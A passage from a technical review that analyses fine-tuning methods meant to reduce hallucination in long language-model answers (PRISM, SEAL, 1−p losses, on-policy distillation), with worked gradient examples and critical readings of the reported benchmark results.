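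Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the token in the written answer, and *N*<sub>fact</sub> is the number of fact-carrying tokens. The weight *α*ₜ equals 1 − *w*ₜ for a fact-carrying token that meets two conditions, called gates, and 0 for every other token. The penalty is close to zero for improbable tokens and grows as *p*ₜ approaches 1.

For one token *y* with a penalty of −*α* log(1 − *p*(*y*)), the gradient is

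$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y} = \alpha\,p(y), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} = -\alpha\,p(y)\,\frac{p(v)}{1-p(y)} \quad (v \neq y).$$

The written token's score therefore falls, and the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Dividing by 1 − *p*(*y*) only splits a total of *α p*(*y*) among the other tokens, so the correction never exceeds *α*. Xu and colleagues, however, write that the division makes the correction stronger when the model is highly confident.

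The model might give "Kelderby" in the school's name a probability of 0.9, because the birthplace is already in the context. The ordinary loss then pushes the token up by 0.1. If the token's risk is 0.4, half of the tokens carry facts and *λ* is 0.1, the penalty pushes it down by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.072, where the factor of 2 comes from averaging the penalty over half as many tokens. The net upward push is 0.028, and it reaches zero at a probability of about 0.93 instead of 1.

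The penalty therefore turns the hard label into a slightly soft one. Unlike label smoothing, which spreads the remaining probability evenly, the penalty divides it among other tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so a town like "Leeds" gets far more of it than "banana".

### How the gates can spare the riskiest tokens

The preference gate applies the penalty only if the written token is already the model's most likely choice. The consistency gate adds a hypothetical test. It multiplies the token's probability *p* by the support weight *w*, shares the difference among the other tokens and requires the written token to stay on top. If *q* is the probability of the strongest rival, the condition is

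$$p\,w \;\ge\; q\,\frac{1-pw}{1-p}.$$

Xu and colleagues added this gate because a penalty that made a rival token more probable than the written one would train the model toward a different continuation.

Suppose again that "Kelderby" in the school's name has a probability of 0.9, and that its strongest rival, "Leeds", has 0.06:

| Risk | Support weight | Kelderby after the hypothetical cut | Leeds after the cut | Penalty weight *α* |
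|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The penalty grows with risk up to about 0.58 and then drops to zero. A token with a risk of 1 is never penalized, whatever the other probabilities. Inherited risk can even cancel a correction. For example, the school sentence's own risk of 0.2 would bring a small penalty, but the 0.7 it inherits from the birthplace brings none.

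This matters most when the model has one clear alternative. If the strongest rival had a probability of 0.01, the penalty would still apply at risks up to about 0.9. The gate also guards against a much larger change than training makes. With the penalty alone and *λ* = 0.1, the probability of "Kelderby" would stay near 0.9 even at a risk of 0.7, far above that of Leeds.

The preference gate has a different limitation. When training first reaches Marrow's birthplace, the model gives "Kelderby" a probability of 0.02, so the gate stays closed and the hard label pushes with its full strength of 0.98. Xu and colleagues train for one epoch, so many facts come up only once, and PRISM would seldom affect how the model learns an unfamiliar one. It would act mainly on risky tokens that the model can already predict, such as the town's name in the next sentence. That might make the model less likely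 to name a school after whatever birthplace it has just written, which is one way an error can spread.

### PRISM's results

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models and compared PRISM with standard SFT, the data filter NOVA, and SEAL, which adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. Their factual score averages three tests. One uses HHEM, a detector that checks whether a text agrees with a supplied source. The others, PopQA and TriviaQA, consist of short questions, each supplied with five retrieved passages.

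| Average factual score | SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 72.96 | 74.35 | 74.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 75.04 | 74.89 | 75.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.47 | 71.42 | 67.15 | 72.91 |

PRISM scored highest on all three models, beating SFT by 0.5, 2.8 and 1.4 points. Its average on general tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following also rose, by 1.7, 3.9 and 0.7 points.

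The largest factual gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. After standard SFT, the 8B Qwen model did worse than the 4B one on PopQA (54.9% against 58.5%) and much worse on IFEval, a test of instruction following (45.7% against 60.8%). All three alternatives raised the 8B model's IFEval score to about 61% despite working in quite different ways, as would happen if the SFT run had gone badly. PRISM's lead over the best alternative is only 0.1 points for one Qwen model and 0.7 for the other.

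Changing the penalty's weight gave uneven results on Qwen3-4B:

| *λ* | Factual average | General average | IFEval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (SFT) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 |

Two of the four settings have lower factual scores than SFT, and there is no steady trend, although Xu and colleagues see a trade-off in which a stronger penalty helps factual scores and hurts general ones. With *λ* at 0.01, IFEval fell by more than 7 points, even though so small a penalty should hardly change the model. Training runs probably differ by chance, which could easily explain a factual gain of 0.5 points too. The paper reports one result for each setting, and its main comparison for this model uses a *λ* of 0.1, the value that scored best on these same tests.

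Xu and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen3-4B that each lacked one part of the method. The version trained with factual spans masked but without the model-aware penalty scored 73.84 on the factual tests and 74.99 on the general ones, slightly below SFT on both. The version trained with the penalty but without the mask scored 74.33 and 72.97, respectively. They conclude that the two parts complement each other, but the factual differences are again small.

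The paper also describes masking, which leaves every risky span out of the loss. The risky claim still remains in the context from which the model learns the next sentence. If the loss skips "Kelderby" as the birthplace, for example, the model can still learn to repeat the word from context in the school's name. Methods such as UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite also remove the claim from the text.

None of these tests requires a long answer from memory, so they can't show whether PRISM stops errors from spreading. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure the models' confidence or test a version without the inheritance rule. Their results are modest evidence that the method keeps answers closer to supplied sources, but they don't test its explanation of hallucination in long answers.

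### A token for rejecting the target

SEAL changes the label when the model disagrees with it. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a rejection token to the vocabulary and move part of the target probability to it:

$$\rho_t = \tau\left(1 - \frac{p(y_t)}{\max_v p(v)}\right).$$

The written token *y*ₜ keeps a target of 1 − *ρ*ₜ, and the rejection token gets *ρ*ₜ. If the written token is already the model's top choice, *ρ*ₜ is 0, so the label stays hard, and an extra term, −log(1 − *p*(reject)), discourages needless rejection. The constant *τ* caps the rejection token's share of the target, and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.5.

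If the model gives "Kelderby" a probability of 0.02 and its top guess, Leeds, 0.40, then *ρ* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.475. The target for Kelderby is 0.525, and the push toward it falls from 0.98 to 0.505. The remaining 0.475 of the target trains the model to signal that it had given this answer a low probability. An ordinary soft label would spread that 0.475 over other towns.

SEAL slows the learning of unknown facts but doesn't prevent it. With *τ* = 0.5, the written token always keeps at least half of the target probability. Once the model matches such a target, Kelderby is its top choice, so *ρ* drops to zero and the label becomes hard again. Many passes through the same data would therefore probably undo much of the benefit.

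During generation, the system never outputs the rejection token but uses its probability as a warning. It uses beam search to develop eight candidate answers in parallel, keeping those with the best scores. It lowers each candidate's log probability by a penalty equal to the average of −log(1 − *p*(reject)) over the answer's tokens.

Huang and colleagues trained three base models for three epochs on 2,000 long answers taken from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, then scored their biographies of other people. The middle rows of the table all use greedy decoding:

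| FActScore on biographies | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 33.05 | 29.85 | 32.30 |
| Standard SFT | 24.95 | 18.13 | 28.08 |
| SFT on well-known subjects only | 28.24 | 19.37 | 28.19 |
| SEAL training, greedy decoding | 27.40 | 20.10 | 28.21 |
| SEAL training and decoding | 29.75 | 21.68 | 29.24 |

Standard SFT lowered accuracy in all three models. For Llama-3-8B, the number of correct claims per biography also fell, from 29.3 to 13.9. By a rough calculation, its biographies contained fewer claims in total, so longer answers can't explain its drop in accuracy.

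SEAL recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the drop. The decoding method accounted for about half of SEAL's gain over SFT in two of the models and nearly all of it in Mistral-Nemo. With greedy decoding, SEAL did about as well as training only on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get many views. Switching to greedy decoding removes both beam search and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rejection token contributes during generation.

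The rejection token carries information about whether the model can answer a question. On 500 questions from PopQA, the token's probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of the questions the model could answer, and the token ranked among the top three for 77.8% of those it couldn't. A system could use this signal to decide which questions to refuse.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they tested SEAL. Relative to SFT, it raised the factual average of Qwen3-8B by 2.1 points, lowered that of Qwen3-4B by 1.1 and left Llama-3.1-8B unchanged. Their tests differed from those in the original SEAL evaluation, and they left out beam search. The gains researchers report for their own methods often shrink when others test them. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five other factuality methods in their original settings, they reproduced none of the published results in full.

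### Giving improbable tokens less weight

PRISM acts on tokens that the model finds likely, while hard labels push most strongly on tokens that it finds unlikely. Li and colleagues weaken that push directly. They replace −log *p* with a family of losses:

$$f_k(p) = \frac{1-p^k}{k}, \qquad \text{push on the written token} = p^k(1-p).$$

As *k* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, with a push of 1 − *p*. At *k* = 1, the loss is 1 − *p* and the push is *p*(1 − *p*), which is small for improbable tokens. A threshold version, also tested, keeps cross-entropy but ignores every token with a probability below 0.2.

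The losses treat an unfamiliar birthplace very differently. The PRISM row uses the risk of 0.4 from the earlier example, and the SEAL row assumes that the top guess has a probability of 0.40 when Kelderby has 0.02:

| Push on "Kelderby" | As the birthplace (*p* = 0.02) | In the school's name (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| PRISM | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| SEAL | 0.505 | 0.10 |
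| 1 − *p* | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy with threshold | 0 | 0.10 |

Which loss works best depends on what the base model already knows. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics, which pretraining had prepared them for well, and on unfamiliar puzzles that show words in large letters made of text characters. With the 1 − *p* loss, the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 22.7% to 36.5%, and the threshold version reached 38.2%. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with cross-entropy and none after training with 1 − *p*. On medical questions, where the models had partial knowledge, the two losses gave similar results.

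In an analysis of a 1.5B mathematics model, most of the harm from cross-entropy came from the least probable tenth of training tokens. Li and colleagues regard these tokens as mostly noise for a strong model. In a biography, though, the least probable tokens would often be names and dates, and some of those would be correct but unknown to the model.

The puzzle result is the relevant one for unknown facts, because a loss that gives improbable tokens little weight can't teach a model much that is new to it. That is a drawback for a developer who wants to add facts, but it should help one who only wants to teach a format, because storing new facts damages old ones. The developer wouldn't need to test what the model knows or use a second model. However, the model would still be trained on confidently worded biographies and could learn to write with the same confidence.

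With the 1 − *p* loss, hard labels also no longer train a model to represent uncertainty. A model that matches the earlier shares of 60% for "physics", 25% for "maths" and 15% for "arts" has an average loss of 1 − (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.555. If it puts all its probability on "physics", its average loss falls to 0.40. The loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it rewards a model for becoming certain of its best guess.

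Training with 1 − *p* is therefore a useful test of the competing explanations. If unknown targets cause most factual errors, this loss should reduce them even though it makes the model more confident. If overconfidence is the main cause, the errors should increase, at least when the system samples its answers. Li and colleagues' main experiments cover reasoning, medicine and puzzles, so they don't show which explanation is right for long factual answers.

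Their results also suggest that using one loss for a whole dataset is too crude. They recommend choosing the loss by the average probability that the base model assigns to the training tokens, which was about 0.8 for mathematics and 0.01 for the puzzles. In a biography, that average would combine easy grammatical tokens with improbable names, hiding the facts that the model lacks.

### Distillation on the model's own outputs

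All these losses still rely on teacher forcing, unlike on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, a teacher model computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) present this method as a remedy for exposure bias.

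This resembles DAgger, with the teacher model in the expert's place. If the student writes that Marrow was born in Leeds, the teacher gives it feedback on how to continue from there. But a teacher model is less reliable than a human expert. It may stay consistent with the error and give "Leeds Grammar School" a high probability, and the student then learns to extend its error. The method should help with unfamiliar text, but with false premises only if the teacher tends to correct them.

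The choice of loss determines whether the student also learns the teacher's facts. Let *p* be the student's probabilities and *q* the teacher's. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} = p(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

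The forward version, KL(*q* ‖ *p*), weights them by the teacher's probabilities and has the familiar gradient *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*).

Suppose the teacher gives Kelderby 0.98 and Leeds and London 0.01 each, while the student gives Leeds 0.60, London 0.38 and Kelderby 0.02. The forward version pushes Kelderby up by 0.96, and the reverse version by only 0.15. If the student gave Kelderby 0.0001, the reverse push would be about 0.001. A student trained with the reverse version therefore hardly learns an answer to which it initially gives almost no probability.

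Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, confirmed this with invented facts. They made 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, and taught the student 20 of them. One teacher also knew the other five tables, and another could combine lookups in branching sequences that the student couldn't solve. After reverse-KL distillation, the students averaged 79% on new branching problems but 13% on questions about those five tables.

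Switching to forward KL raised the score on the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Training on the student's own text instead of the teacher's made almost no difference to these scores, but it raised the probability of correct solutions on the branching problems.

The same pattern held for real questions. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about recent events until it answered 84.6% of them correctly. Distillation with reverse KL on the same questions left the student at 9.6%, slightly below its initial 11.3%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher, however, raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%.

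If storing unknown facts is what damages old ones, this weakness could make reverse KL a safe way to teach a style of answering. But Tang and Yang measured short answers and didn't count false claims in longer ones.

Few studies seem to measure factual precision in long answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) do so in *Only Say What You Know*, for models that reason in writing before they answer. They checked the claims in each reasoning step with a search engine and labeled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers to rely only on the reliable steps. They fine-tuned the models on the labeled reasoning and the new answers with hard token labels. They then applied reverse-KL distillation on the smaller models' own outputs, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher for the Qwen models.

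For Qwen3-4B, the distillation stage raised average precision on five sets of prompts from 64.1% to 65.0%. A measure of how many supported claims the answers contain, relative to an expected number, rose more, from 68.7% to 73.1%. The model therefore wrote more supported claims at nearly the same precision. Luo and colleagues report the first stage's effect separately for Qwen3-8B, where it raised average precision much more, from 60.2% to 70.8%, using hard labels throughout.

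The experiment doesn't show that training the student on its own text helped, because the teacher was larger and Luo and colleagues didn't compare the result with distillation on text the teacher had generated. They also didn't test whether one error in an answer became less likely to lead to another.

A teacher's probabilities reflect what a stronger model would write, which may be false. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes training a model on its own answers without a teacher. The model splits its answers into atomic claims and checks them against external sources. The results become rewards for individual tokens in reinforcement learning. A biography that wrongly gives Leeds as Marrow's birthplace would lose reward for that claim, and again for the school if the sources contradict it.
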